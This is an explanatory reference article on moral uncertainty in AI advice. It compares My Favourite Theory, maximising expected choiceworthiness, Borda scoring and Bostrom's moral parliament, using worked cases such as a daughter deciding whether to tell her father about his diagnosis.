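# Moral parliaments and credence-weighted aggregation of ethical theories in AI advice

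## Moral uncertainty and the advice an AI might give

Moral uncertainty is not knowing which moral theory or principle is correct. It differs from factual uncertainty, which concerns how things are or what an action would bring about. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) give the example of Alice, who can spend £20 on a restaurant meal or on four bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. She knows what the money would do in either case, but she may not know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are, and therefore whether she has to give it away. More facts about malaria would not resolve this uncertainty.

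Most real decisions involve both empirical and moral uncertainty. A daughter who wonders whether to tell her father that he is seriously ill may not know how he would take the news, and his doctor or an old friend could help her with that. She may also not know whether she owes him the truth even if it makes him miserable, and she could still be unsure of this if she could predict his reaction perfectly.

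MacAskill and colleagues argue that people who feel no such doubt about contested moral questions should feel some, because ethics is difficult and equally thoughtful people disagree. They also cite psychological research on overconfidence, in which people who claimed to be 98% certain of something were wrong about 30% of the time. Those experiments used questions whose answers researchers could look up. MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can score moral beliefs that way, so applying the finding to ethics assumes that people are no better calibrated there than elsewhere.

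### People who ask an AI what to do

AI models that give advice often face this problem. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) drew on a random sample of one million conversations with Claude, its AI model, from March and April 2026. After keeping one conversation per user, about 639,000 remained, and in roughly 38,000 of these (6%) people asked what they should do in their own lives. Ethics was one of nine domains, but not one of the four (health, career, relationships and personal finance) that made up 76% of these requests for guidance. That ranking probably understates how often moral questions come up, because Anthropic filed each conversation under its most prominent topic, and a moral question about a parent's diagnosis could easily count as health. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) lists, among the questions people bring to chatbots, whether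 to report a colleague, how to weigh a family member's care and whether to break a confidence.

An AI adviser answers many people whose moral views conflict, and its developers do not know which of those views is right. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) point out in *Beyond Verdicts* that questions on which people can reasonably disagree often have no single correct answer. This claim differs from moral uncertainty, which supposes that some theory is correct but that we cannot tell which. A developer who accepts either claim still needs a way to decide what the system recommends when theories conflict. Research on the moral competence of language models has mostly avoided this problem. Of the 69 papers that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed, 52 compared the models' judgments with a reference standard, while 10 assessed whether a verdict fell within reasonable bounds.

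A developer who adopts no explicit method still releases a model with moral leanings from its training. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) cites work by Sachdeva and van Nuenen, who found low agreement between models on everyday dilemmas, so the advice people get depends partly on which product they use. It can also depend on their wording. According to *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, two users who describe the same facts with opposite phrasings may receive opposite but equally confident advice.

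Models also seem to register less moral conflict than people do. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) used choices between pairs of patients with different profiles and found that language models expressed indecision in very few cases, significantly less often than human respondents. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) found that models matched human judgments on dilemmas where people largely agreed, but on contested dilemmas they missed much of the human disagreement and relied on a narrower range of values. Later models may behave differently. These findings also do not establish that weighing several moral theories would produce better advice, since a model that always followed a single theory would also be stable. They do give a developer a reason to decide how the system should handle moral disagreement rather than leave the matter to training.

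### Options, credences and scores

The literature on moral uncertainty describes a decision in terms of options, credences and choiceworthiness. An option is something the person could do, and the list of options should cover every possibility without overlap. A credence is a degree of belief, from 0 to 1, that a given moral theory is correct. An option's choiceworthiness is how good a choice it is according to one theory, which MacAskill and colleagues describe as the strength of the reasons for choosing it.

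Three families of theory come up most often. Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total wellbeing. Deontologists hold that people have duties, such as the duty not to lie, which can bind them even when breaking the duty would do more good. Virtue ethicists start from character and ask what an honest, kind and sensible person would do. The "theories" in a decision can also be positions on a single disputed question, such as whether killing someone is morally equivalent to letting them die.

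The Diagnosis case, constructed for this reference, illustrates the vocabulary. A daughter knows that her father has a serious illness, but he does not know. She asks an AI adviser whether to tell him. The adviser has a credence of 0.6 in an honesty theory and 0.4 in a welfare theory. To exclude factual uncertainty, the case assumes that everyone agrees on how the father would react to each option. The choiceworthiness scores are as follows.

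| Option | Honesty theory (credence 0.6) | Welfare theory (credence 0.4) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tell him everything | 10 | 0 |
| Say nothing | 0 | 10 |
| Ask him how much he wants to know | 7 | 6 |

On the honesty theory, asking is nearly as good as telling, because the daughter deceives nobody and her father can learn the whole truth if he wants to. On the welfare theory, asking spares him details he would rather not hear, though the question will worry him.

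What these numbers mean depends on their scale. If the scores are ordinal, only their order matters. The honesty column then ranks telling first, asking second and silence last, and replacing 10, 7 and 0 with 10, 1 and 0 would not change the theory. If the scores are cardinal, the sizes of the gaps also matter, so a 7 means that asking is seven tenths of the way from the worst option to the best.

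The most important cardinal scale in this literature is the interval scale, whose zero point and unit are conventions, like those of the Celsius scale. If CW is a theory's choiceworthiness function, then k × CW + c represents the theory equally well for any positive k and any c. For example, multiplying the honesty scores by 3 and adding 5 changes them from 10, 7 and 0 to 35, 26 and 5. The score for asking is still 21/30, or seven tenths, of the way from the lowest score to the highest.

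Each column has its own unit, so the table doesn't show whether the ten-point gap between telling and silence under the honesty theory matters as much as the ten-point gap under the welfare theory. The two gaps look equal only because both columns happen to run from 0 to 10.

### Following the likeliest theory or the likeliest option

The simplest rule for the adviser is My Favourite Theory, under which it chooses an option permitted by the theory with the highest credence. Under a similar rule, My Favourite Option, it adds up the credences of all the theories that permit each option and chooses the option most likely to be permissible. A large part of the appeal of both rules is that neither requires comparing the two columns of the table.

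My Favourite Theory and My Favourite Option both depend on what each ethical theory permits. MacAskill and colleagues generally treat an option as permissible on a theory only if the theory ranks no other available option higher. On that reading, the honesty theory permits only telling everything, and the welfare theory permits only saying nothing. Under My Favourite Theory, the adviser follows the honesty theory, which has a credence of 0.6 against 0.4 for the welfare theory, and recommends telling everything. My Favourite Option gives the same answer because telling everything has a 0.6 chance of being permissible, saying nothing has a 0.4 chance, and asking has no chance.

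So neither rule selects the one option that each theory rates fairly highly. Both rules depend only on which option each theory ranks first, not on the gaps between scores, so they would still recommend telling him everything if asking scored 9.9 in both columns or 0.1 in both. This result depends on the strict reading of "permissible". If each theory instead permitted any option scoring 6 or more, asking would be certain to be permissible and My Favourite Option would select it, while My Favourite Theory would allow either telling or asking.

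MacAskill and colleagues describe a medical case with the same structure. Susan, a doctor, has one vial of a drug and two dying patients, a human named Anne and a chimpanzee named Charlotte. Giving Anne the whole vial leaves her with a welfare of 50 and Charlotte with 0. Giving it all to Charlotte leaves her with 100 and Anne with 0. Splitting it leaves each with 49. Susan is sure that she should add up welfare, but she thinks it equally likely that a chimpanzee's welfare counts fully or not at all. If it does not count, the totals are 50 for treating Anne, 0 for treating Charlotte and 49 for splitting. If it counts fully, the totals are 50, 100 and 98.

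Splitting the drug is therefore certain to be slightly wrong, and both rules exclude it. But treating either patient alone carries an even chance of a serious wrong, so splitting looks like the only choice that is not reckless. MacAskill and colleagues call an option "permissible" if a single theory allows it, and "appropriate" if a conscientious person should choose it in light of all her credences. An option can be appropriate even if every theory she takes seriously forbids it.

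The two rules agree in the Diagnosis case, but they can come apart. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, describe a diner named Kira who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has credence 0.4 in a theory on which only human welfare counts, and it permits only the pie. Her other theories are these:

- one that counts the welfare of pigs but not of clams (0.3), which permits only the linguine;
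- one that counts the welfare of all animals (0.1), which permits only the curry;
- a flat prohibition on eating pork (0.2), which permits both the linguine and the curry.

My Favourite Theory selects the pie, while My Favourite Option selects the linguine because it is the most likely to be permissible, with a probability of 0.5 compared with 0.4 for the pie and 0.3 for the curry.

My Favourite Theory and My Favourite Option also differ in what happens when one theory is split into two. Suppose the adviser notices that its honesty theory is really two theories with credence 0.3 each, which disagree about white lies but agree about everything in the Diagnosis case. The welfare theory, still at 0.4, now has the highest credence, so My Favourite Theory switches from telling everything to saying nothing, although no one has learned anything about the father or the value of honesty. My Favourite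 Option still recommends telling everything, because the two honesty theories together give that option 0.6. Some defenders of My Favourite Theory answer this objection by specifying when two views count as one theory, but their answer doesn't address the neglect of the middle option.

Three kinds of proposal are meant to use more of the information in the table. One is to multiply each theory's scores by its credence, add up the results for each option and choose the option with the highest total, a method called maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC). Another is to imagine a moral parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its credence, and to follow the delegates' vote. The third is to choose the agreement that the theories would reach if they bargained with one another.

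### A short history

Catholic theologians debated a version of the problem as part of casuistry, the study of particular cases of conscience. Bartolomé de Medina wrote on it in 1577, Blaise Pascal in 1657 and Alphonsus Liguori in 1755. *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, a 2024 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry by Christian Tarsney, Teruji Thomas and William MacAskill, describes the two sides of the seventeenth-century dispute. The Jansenists held that one should avoid any action with even a small probability of being wrong. The more permissive Jesuits held, for instance, that one may act if the principle permitting the action is at least as probable as the principle forbidding it. In the Diagnosis case, on the strict reading of "permissible", the Jansenist rule would forbid all the daughter's options, since each is wrong on a theory with a credence of at least 0.4. The Jesuit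 rule would let her tell her father everything.

Analytic philosophers returned to the subject in the late twentieth century, some of them through the ethics of abortion. Newberry and Ord count a 1977 paper by Ted Lockhart among the early treatments and single out a 1996 paper by Edward Gracely. Gracely argued that the judgments of different ethical theories cannot be compared, and concluded that one should act on the theory most likely to be right. Lockhart named this position My Favourite Theory in his book *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2000), but he defended a version of the expected-value approach. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sustained attention to the problem dates from that book.

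Nick Bostrom suggested the moral parliament in 2006 and developed it with Toby Ord. Bostrom (2009) first presented it publicly in a blog post, *Moral uncertainty*, on 1 January 2009. He described it as a kind of metaphor that he and Ord did not think was literally and exactly correct, and he asked readers for something better. Newberry and Ord published the first formal account in 2021.

When MacAskill and colleagues published their book on moral uncertainty in 2020, they could find only one earlier modern book on the subject and fewer than twenty articles that dealt with it at length. Their default is to maximise expected choiceworthiness when ethical theories give options cardinal scores on a common scale, and they defend other methods when the theories do not.

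## The case for maximising expected choiceworthiness

MEC recommends the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness (EC). For an option o, this is

EC(o) = Σ p_i × CW_i(o)

where the sum runs over all the theories, p_i is the credence in theory i, and CW_i(o) is the choiceworthiness of o according to theory i. The credences add up to 1, so EC is a weighted average of the scores.

If one point on the honesty scale is worth as much as one point on the welfare scale, the Diagnosis case works out like this:

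| Option | Honesty theory | Welfare theory | EC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tell him everything | 0.6 × 10 = 6.0 | 0.4 × 0 = 0 | 6.0 |
| Say nothing | 0.6 × 0 = 0 | 0.4 × 10 = 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Ask him how much he wants to know | 0.6 × 7 = 4.2 | 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 | 6.6 |

MEC recommends asking, which My Favourite Theory and My Favourite Option both exclude. Asking has the highest total when the credence in the honesty theory is between about 0.36 and 0.67. If the credence is higher, MEC recommends telling him everything, and if it is lower, MEC recommends saying nothing.

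The answer also depends on the exchange rate between the two scales. If a welfare point were worth less than 0.75 of an honesty point, telling would win, and if it were worth more than about 2.6 honesty points, silence would win. Where each scale's zero sits makes no difference. Adding 5 to every honesty score, for example, adds 3 to all three totals and leaves their order unchanged. MEC therefore requires a way to compare gaps across theories, but not absolute levels.

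MacAskill and Ord (2018), in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, observed that philosophers often treated MEC as the default view but had offered little positive argument for it. They defended it only for cases where expected choiceworthiness can be calculated, which requires definite credences and a common scale.

### Stakes, and how theories divide

In the case of Susan's vial, splitting the drug has an expected choiceworthiness of 73.5, while giving it all to either patient has 50. Splitting scores higher because maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC) takes into account how wrong an option might be as well as how likely it is to be wrong.

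MacAskill and colleagues also describe someone who could seriously harm many people to prevent a slightly greater harm to others, and who is 51% confident that doing harm is no worse than allowing it. Refusing would be a minor wrong if she is right about doing and allowing, but going ahead would be a grave one if she is mistaken. Under both My Favourite rules, she should go ahead because of that 51%, which looks reckless. For the same reason, Newberry and Ord think that MEC would probably recommend the lentil curry to Kira, because her choice matters far more under the theories that forbid the other dishes than under the theory that favours the pork pie.

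Critics object that this sensitivity makes MEC too demanding. Peter Singer has argued that people in affluent countries must give a large part of their income to the very poor, and that refusing is as wrong as walking past a drowning child. Most people who reject the argument should still have some credence in it, and they agree that giving is at least permissible. MEC therefore seems to require them to give, however unlikely they think Singer's conclusion is.

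MacAskill and colleagues reply that this objection counts the same consideration twice. If the cost to the giver is a reason to doubt Singer's view, it should already have lowered the credence in that view. They add that a person has some reason to spend money on herself and her family, so on some views there is a moral reason against giving. To compare the two sides, they assume that saving a child's life costs $3,200. They judge that it would be wrong to refuse to spend this much even for a one-in-ten chance of saving a drowning child, but they are much less sure about a one-in-a-hundred chance. So the stakes if Singer is right are perhaps 10 to 100 times the stakes if he is wrong. On those figures, someone with a credence of 0.1 or more in his view should give, and someone with a credence below 0.01 may keep the money. They call this estimate very rough, and it gives no answer for people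 between the two thresholds, but it does show that MEC isn't automatically biased towards sacrifice.

MEC's recommendation also doesn't depend on how one divides up the theories. When the honesty theory is split in two, 0.6 × 7 becomes 0.3 × 7 + 0.3 × 7 and the total for asking is still 6.6, whereas the same split changed the recommendation under My Favourite Theory. Two defenders of My Favourite Theory, Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, propose to count two views as one theory only if a person is certain that they will never recommend different actions. MacAskill and colleagues reply with the case of Tracy, who has 2% credence in utilitarianism and 98% in giving priority to the worse off. She is unsure exactly how much extra weight the worse off should get, so the 98% consists of 98 theories with 1% each. Utilitarianism is then her favourite theory, and under My Favourite Theory she must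 follow it even where all 98 others forbid what it requires. Under MEC, utilitarianism would prevail only if its gap in choiceworthiness between the options were more than 49 times the average gap on the other theories. My Favourite Option also handles Tracy's case well, so this argument counts only against My Favourite Theory.

### Is moral uncertainty like factual uncertainty?

Sensitivity to stakes does not establish that an adviser should multiply each theory's choiceworthiness score by its credence and add the results, so MacAskill and colleagues draw a parallel with expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under factual uncertainty. It tells people to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and choose the option with the highest sum. They note that people are uncertain about many kinds of proposition, including biological and mathematical ones,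 and that nobody adopts a special decision rule for biology. A different rule for moral propositions alone would be arbitrary, unless moral uncertainty differs in some relevant way.

One possible reason to treat moral uncertainty differently from empirical uncertainty is that moral truths, if there are any, are necessary. A coin could have landed either way, but a fundamental moral theory is either true or false in all circumstances, so it seems odd to speak of its chances. MacAskill and colleagues respond with the example of a bet that pays $1 if the 1,000th decimal digit of π is a 7. That digit could not have been different either, but someone who has not worked it out should have a credence of about 0.1 that it is a 7 and should pay up to 10 cents for the bet. They acknowledge that standard probability theory assigns every necessary truth a probability of 1, so a formal theory of such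 credences would have to depart from it.

Repetition might be another difference. Someone who takes many independent gambles can expect good and bad luck to roughly even out. Moral errors do not even out, because if the welfare theory is false, it is false every time she relies on it. However, people also use expected values for one-off decisions, so this difference counts against MEC only if it also counts against that practice.

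Other critics question the motive for moral hedging. Someone who hedges against factual risk cares about the people she might hurt, whereas someone who hedges between moral theories seems to care about rightness as such, which the philosopher Brian Weatherson regards as a kind of fetishism. MacAskill and colleagues think a good person cares about both people and rightness. The daughter can care about her father's feelings and his right to the truth, and also about not wronging him when she is unsure which matters more.

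Moral theories often also treat an act as admirable but not required, a distinction with no obvious counterpart in a list of outcomes. MEC only assigns higher and lower scores. Most accounts distinguish such acts by something other than the strength of the reasons for them, such as whether they deserve praise, and MEC can leave that aside. On other accounts, there is more reason to do the admirable act. MacAskill and colleagues would then give it the higher score, and MEC could recommend it over an alternative that every theory permits.

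Their best argument for equal treatment concerns a diner who is certain that she should not eat an animal that is a person, but is unsure whether a chicken is one. She cannot tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about which capacities make something a person. If the two kinds of uncertainty called for different rules, she might have to work hard to classify her doubt before ordering dinner, which seems absurd.

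But even this example supports only the claim that one rule should cover both factual and moral uncertainty, without settling which rule. Lara Buchak, for instance, defends a version of expected utility theory that gives extra weight to risk. MacAskill and colleagues accept that if she is right about factual uncertainty, an adviser should weigh moral risk in the same way. The parallel also assumes a common scale of value. One scale covers every outcome in a factual gamble, but each moral theory has its own, and philosophers disagree about what, if anything, could determine how to convert between them.

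### Theories that only rank the options

Some theories do not have an interval scale. One way to measure the gaps between a theory's options is to look at how it ranks gambles. If a utilitarian is indifferent between saving one person for certain and a 50% chance of saving two, saving the second person adds as much value as saving the first. This method fails for theories that break the axioms of expected utility theory. MacAskill and colleagues think Kant's ethics is probably one of them. It ranks murder below lying, and lying below failing to help someone in need, but they think it makes no sense to ask which gap is larger.

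For such theories they use the Borda Rule, a voting method. An option's Borda score on a theory is the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it. With three options and no ties, the scores are 2, 0 and −2. The adviser multiplies each score by its credence in the theory and adds up the results for each option as before.

Their example is a judge, Julia, who is very confident that a defendant is innocent but knows that a crowd will riot, and that several people will die, if she acquits him. She can convict him, order a retrial or acquit him. She has three theories:

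- a form of utilitarianism (0.35), which ranks the options convict, retrial, acquit;
- common-sense morality (0.34), which ranks them retrial, acquit, convict;
- a deontological theory (0.31), which ranks them acquit, retrial, convict.

The weighted scores are −0.60 for convicting, 0.68 for the retrial and −0.08 for acquitting. She would convict under both My Favourite rules, although theories with a combined credence of 0.65 rank convicting last.

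The Borda Rule does not always favour the compromise. If both theories in the Diagnosis case supplied only rankings, telling him everything would score 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.4, asking would score 0 and silence would score −0.4, so the adviser would recommend telling him everything. Asking won under MEC because it scored well above the midpoint on both theories, and rankings don't include that information.

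A voting method could instead select any option that beats each of the others in a head-to-head comparison. MacAskill and colleagues reject all such methods because raising one's credence in a theory can change the winner to an option that the theory ranks lower. In one of their examples, this happens with the method they test when a military commander's credence in a theory rises from 1/16 to 5/20. Scoring rules such as Borda's never have this problem, but they depend on how finely one lists the options, since splitting one option into two near-identical ones changes the counts. To prevent this, MacAskill and colleagues give each option a share of a fixed total and add up shares instead of counting options, so that splitting an option also splits its share.

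### Combining different kinds of information

An adviser with credence in several kinds of theory could first apply MEC to the theories that share a scale, then bring in those with separate scales, and finally use the Borda Rule to add those that only rank options. MacAskill and colleagues show how this step-by-step method goes wrong. Suppose a ranking-only theory with credence 4/9 places option A above B and B above C. A second theory, with credence 2/9, scores them 20, 10 and 0. A third, with credence 3/9 and the same scale as the second, scores them 0, 10 and 20.

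The first step merges the two scoring theories into a single ranking with C on top and a weight of 5/9. That outvotes the remaining 4/9, so C wins, even though theories with a combined credence of 6/9 rank A first. If the adviser then abandons the second theory and scales up its other credences in proportion, A wins, even though that theory favours A, because the ranking-only theory now has a weight of 4/7.

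MacAskill and colleagues therefore tentatively prefer to combine all the theories in one step. They rescale the Borda scores and the cardinal scores to have the same variance, a measure of how widely scores spread around their average, and then take the credence-weighted sum. Theories that already share a scale are rescaled together, which preserves the comparisons between them. Suppose the honesty theory in the Diagnosis case supplied only a ranking while the welfare theory kept its scores. After rescaling to a variance of 1, telling him everything would total about 0.22, asking 0.06 and silence −0.28. The rescaled Borda scores only determine how much influence a theory without cardinal scores should have, and do not measure choiceworthiness.

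Christian Tarsney pointed out to them that the one-step method can also respond perversely to new credences when the facts are uncertain too. They prefer to fix this by taking a single expectation over moral theories and factual possibilities together. The drawback is that the adviser would apply expected utility theory even on behalf of a moral theory that calls for more caution about risk.

### Giving an absolute prohibition a number

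Absolute prohibitions are harder to include in an expected-value calculation, because no amount of good is supposed to outweigh a violation. MacAskill and colleagues discuss Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie that slightly harms someone. He has 99% credence in utilitarianism, under which lying has a net value of 9.9 lives, and 1% in an absolutist theory that values saving lives but forbids lying whatever the consequences.

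If the absolutist theory assigns a lie a value of minus infinity, lying has an expected choiceworthiness of minus infinity, however small Doug's credence in that theory. But the calculation would not reliably forbid the lie, because Doug should also have some credence in a theory on which letting the ten people die is absolutely wrong, so honesty has an expected choiceworthiness of minus infinity too. If he also has some credence in infinite positive values, the sums are undefined and MEC gives no recommendation.

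Assigning a lie a large finite disvalue makes the calculation possible again, but the ban is then no longer absolute. If the absolutist theory also counts the ten lives as 10 and treats a lie as equivalent to losing D lives, lying has the higher expected choiceworthiness whenever D is below about 990. A larger D would stop Doug from lying here, but the theory would then permit a lie that saved more than D lives. An adviser could avoid choosing D by hand by giving the worst possible act the same score on every theory. Suppose the worst act under a bounded form of utilitarianism is to force 10 billion people to live in agony. A lie would then count as equally bad under absolutism, and MacAskill and colleagues calculate that a credence of 0.000001% in absolutism would be enough to stop someone from lying to a murderer to save her family.

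The first of their two alternatives is to treat the absolutist theory as a ranking and give it Borda scores. With only two options, Doug's 99% credence then easily outweighs the 1%, so he should lie. This keeps the order of the options but discards the claim that sets absolutism apart, since a theory that ranked honesty only slightly above lying would have the same influence.

The second is a lexical score, a pair of numbers in which the second matters only when the first is tied. Absolutism counts lies in the first number and lives in the second, so lying to save ten people scores (−1, 10) against (0, 0) for honesty. Utilitarianism can fit this scale in two ways. If it agrees with absolutism about the value of a life, lying scores (0, 9.9) and absolutism determines the result. If it agrees about the wrongness of a lie, lying scores (99, 0). Doug can divide his credence between the two versions,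 and lying wins if he gives the second version at least one ninety-ninth of his credence in absolutism, or about 0.01% of his total credence.

MacAskill and colleagues admit that the first version seems more plausible. The lexical solution therefore lets Doug lie only because a tiny credence in the less plausible version outweighs everything else, and the infinite score was objectionable for much the same reason. They mainly reply that infinite values cause the same trouble under factual uncertainty, as with a small chance of an infinitely good heaven, and that any solution found there should carry over. They concede that nobody has found a fully satisfactory solution, so MEC has the same unsolved problem as the expected utility theory they model it on.

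## The case for a parliament that votes

MEC needs every theory's scores on a common scale, and it handles absolute prohibitions badly. Bostrom had similar worries in 2009. Many moral theories deny that people should always maximise expected utility, so he doubted that anyone could simply plug them into an expected-utility calculation. He thought even theories that do score outcomes were hard to combine. Suppose someone could create a happy person who would be less happy than the people who already exist. This might add 5 units to total happiness and lower average happiness by 2. Someone who divides her credence between total and average utilitarianism can't tell from those numbers whether to go ahead, because she doesn't know how a unit of one compares with a unit of the other.

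In the moral parliament, a theory's influence comes only from its number of delegates, so nobody has to convert one theory's scores into another's.

### How the parliament reaches a decision

Bostrom described the procedure in a paragraph, and Newberry and Ord later filled in more of the rules. In the Diagnosis case it would go like this:

1. Each theory receives seats in proportion to its credence. In a parliament of 100, the honesty theory has 60 delegates and the welfare theory has 40.
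2. The parliament takes up one or more motions, each with a list of options. Newberry and Ord leave the choice of motions to common sense, although the size of the agenda affects how consistent the decisions are.
3. The delegates negotiate. They can trade votes on one motion for votes on another, add new options to a motion, or agree to vote together for a compromise.
4. Each delegate casts one vote on each motion, believing that proportional chances voting will decide the result. An option with 40 of the 100 votes would then have a 40% chance of winning.
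5. No lottery takes place. The option with the most votes wins, as in ordinary plurality voting, and that is what the daughter should do.

The power to add options matters because people asking for advice often list too few. If the daughter had asked only whether to tell her father or keep quiet, a delegate could have proposed asking him how much he wants to know.

Vote trading lets a small group of delegates win on the issues it cares about most. Bostrom's example is a person with 10% credence in total utilitarianism and 90% in egoism, who might donate part of her income to research on existential risks (threats to humanity's survival) and otherwise live selfishly. Suppose her parliament has 100 delegates and faces ten motions, one of them on the donation. Without a deal, the ten utilitarian delegates expect a 10% chance of winning each motion. They offer to vote with the egoists on the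 other nine if the egoists support the donation. The egoists' expected chance of winning would rise by 10 percentage points on each of those nine motions and fall by 90 on the donation. Both sides should accept if the donation matters less to the egoists, and more to the utilitarians, than an average one of the other nine motions. All 100 delegates then vote for the donation, and it passes.

### Why the delegates must believe in the lottery

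If the delegates knew that the option with the most votes would win, the 90 egoists would have no reason to make this trade, because they would win every motion without ten more votes. Bostrom introduced the imagined lottery to remove what he called the "artificial 50% threshold", above which a majority bloc has absolute power.

The same thing happens in the Diagnosis case. Under an openly announced plurality vote, the 60 honesty delegates would vote to tell the father everything, which scores 10 for them, rather than ask him, which scores 7. If the delegates believe in the lottery, they expect a 60% chance of telling him and a 40% chance of silence. The honesty side then expects 0.6 × 10 = 6 and the welfare side 0.4 × 10 = 4, written (6, 4). Asking him scores (7, 6), so both sides gain by agreeing to vote for it.

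They could also agree to split their votes. If 80 delegates voted for asking and 20 for telling, the expected scores would be (7.6, 4.8), which both sides also prefer to (6, 4). The welfare side would reject any split between asking and telling that gave asking less than two thirds of the votes, and the honesty side would reject any split between asking and silence that gave asking less than six sevenths. For any deal that leaves votes on both telling and silence, there is another that both sides would prefer. So asking gets the most votes however the two sides share the gains, and the parliament recommends it, as MEC does.

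Research on human voters supports Bostrom's reason for the lottery. Heitzig and Simmons (2020), in *Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus*, consider three factions, each with a favourite option that the other two dislike, and a compromise that all three like only a little less than their own favourites. If one faction has more than half the votes and everyone votes strategically, nearly all existing voting methods do not select the compromise. Most of these methods elect the largest faction's favourite for certain, and the rest give each faction's favourite a chance equal to that faction's share of the voters.

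The last group shows that belief in a lottery is not enough. In the Diagnosis case, one honesty delegate who moves her vote from telling to asking lowers her own side's expected score by 0.03 and raises the other side's by 0.06. A welfare delegate who moves his vote from silence to asking lowers his side's score by 0.04 and raises the other side's by 0.07. Each side therefore loses if it moves votes alone, and asking wins only if both sides can commit to moving together. Heitzig and Simmons build such promises into the ballot in one of their methods, where a voter who rates an option at 13 approves of it only if fewer than 13% of voters withhold approval. In the moral parliament, delegates must make these promises in the negotiation before the vote, so the negotiation rules must make them binding.

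The chances also need to be proportional to the votes. *Towards a New Democracy* discusses an assembly that seeks consensus but chooses at random between the last two alternatives if it finds none. Falling back on a majority vote would tempt the majority to negotiate in bad faith, but a random choice tempts the minority to do the same. If both alternatives have equal chances, a single dissenter could hold out for a 50% chance of getting her way. Under proportional chances voting, one dissenter among 100 delegates could hold out for only a 1% chance.

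A real lottery would sometimes select an option that almost every delegate opposed. In more than 2.5 million simulated decisions, Heitzig and Simmons found that voters' average satisfaction was about 67% under several majority-based methods, 61% under the two lottery methods they recommend, and 57% under a plain random ballot, where 0% means a voter's least preferred option and 100% the favourite. Newberry and Ord avoid the risk by letting the delegates believe a lottery will decide, then counting the votes in the ordinary way. Heitzig and Simmons did not test this arrangement, since their simulated voters knew which method would decide.

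### Kira's Dinner and the size of the stakes

Newberry and Ord apply the procedure to Kira's choice of dinner. Her parliament has 40 delegates for the view that only human welfare counts, 30 for the view that pigs count too but clams don't, 10 for the view that all animals count, and 20 for the view that pork is forbidden. My Favourite Theory would choose the pork pie and My Favourite Option the linguine, but Newberry and Ord think the parliament would most plausibly choose the lentil curry. Few delegates would put the curry first, but none strongly oppose it, while 60 strongly oppose the pie and 10 strongly oppose the linguine.

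Newberry and Ord reach this verdict informally, as they do their view that MEC would also recommend the curry. Their example includes no scores, and they do not work through the bargaining.

The parliament's verdict is hard to derive if dinner is the only motion. The 40 human-welfare delegates rank the curry last, because Kira would enjoy it least. The 30 delegates who count pigs but not clams rank it below the linguine. Neither group can get anything in return for voting for it, so if both care only about their expected scores, the curry gets at most 30 votes, from the other two groups, and the pie gets 40. The curry becomes a plausible verdict if the parliament also votes on other motions. Dinner matters little to the human-welfare delegates, so they could give up the pie in exchange for votes on something that matters more to them.

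The parliament therefore responds to stakes mainly through trade. Greaves, in *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, describes someone with 90% credence that eating meat is permissible and slightly better than abstaining, and 10% credence that it is seriously wrong. MEC would probably tell her to abstain. But with only two options, neither is better than the lottery for both sides, so they have no deal to make. Under Newberry and Ord's rules, the vote is 90 to 10 for eating meat, however wrong the minority thinks it is.

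A participant in *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, a 2014 online discussion that tried to formalise Bostrom's model, raised the same objection and called the result "pretty terrible". Others suggested letting delegates negotiate before they know which decisions will come up, or adding dummy motions for them to trade over. Either change would give the minority something to offer, but the recommendation would then depend on which hypothetical decisions the delegates considered, as well as on the one the person faces.

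### Can the parliament reach compromises that MEC cannot?

Newberry and Ord argue that the parliament captures our intuitions about compromise better than MEC does. They imagine two theories and two options, A and B. One theory rates A highly and B as barely conscionable, and the other does the reverse. Many people would feel that neither option is acceptable and that a middle option, at least fairly good on both theories, would be more appropriate.

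Suppose each option is a point on a graph, with one theory's score on each axis. MEC treats points as equally good if they lie on the same straight line of a particular slope, which depends on the credences and the exchange rate between the theories. Whatever the slope, MEC cannot select a middle option that lies below the line joining A and B. It can select one above that line, but only for a narrow range of slopes, according to Newberry and Ord. They think the parliament could find both kinds of compromise.

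This reference's own derivation tests MEC on a version of the Diagnosis case that replaces asking the father with a weaker compromise, which scores 5 on honesty and 4 on welfare. If w is the total weight on the honesty score after combining the credence and the exchange rate, the welfare score has weight 1 − w. Telling him then scores 10w, silence scores 10(1 − w), and the compromise scores 5w + 4(1 − w) = 4 + w. The compromise beats telling only if w is below 4/9 and beats silence only if w is above 6/11. No weight satisfies both conditions, so MEC never selects the compromise.

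But the delegates wouldn't select it either. Without a deal, they expect (6, 4), so the honesty side would lose a point by accepting the compromise and the welfare side would gain nothing.

This result holds for any credence p in the honesty theory. The lottery between telling and silence has expected scores of 10p and 10(1 − p), which add up to 10. If an option is better than the lottery for one side and no worse for the other, its two scores must add up to more than 10. It then lies above the line joining (10, 0) and (0, 10), so MEC would select it over both extremes at some weighting. The same reasoning applies to any two extremes that the theories rank in opposite orders, because the expected scores of a lottery between them fall on the line that joins them. The weaker compromise also could not get in as part of a larger deal, because both sides would do better if they divided its votes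 55 to 45 between telling and silence, which averages (5.5, 4.5).

So a parliament that selects a compromise below the line needs either a different voting rule or risk-averse delegates. Risk-averse delegates might, for example, judge gambles by the average square root of the score. The lottery is then worth 0.6 × √10, or about 1.9, to the honesty side, and the compromise is worth √5, or about 2.2. For the welfare side, the figures are about 1.3 and 2, so both sides vote for the compromise.

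Such delegates probably would not represent their theories faithfully. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) measures choiceworthiness by how each theory ranks gambles. On that measure, the honesty theory treats a guaranteed 6 as equal to a 60% chance of 10 and a 40% chance of 0. A delegate who prefers a guaranteed 5 to that gamble is more cautious than the theory she represents.

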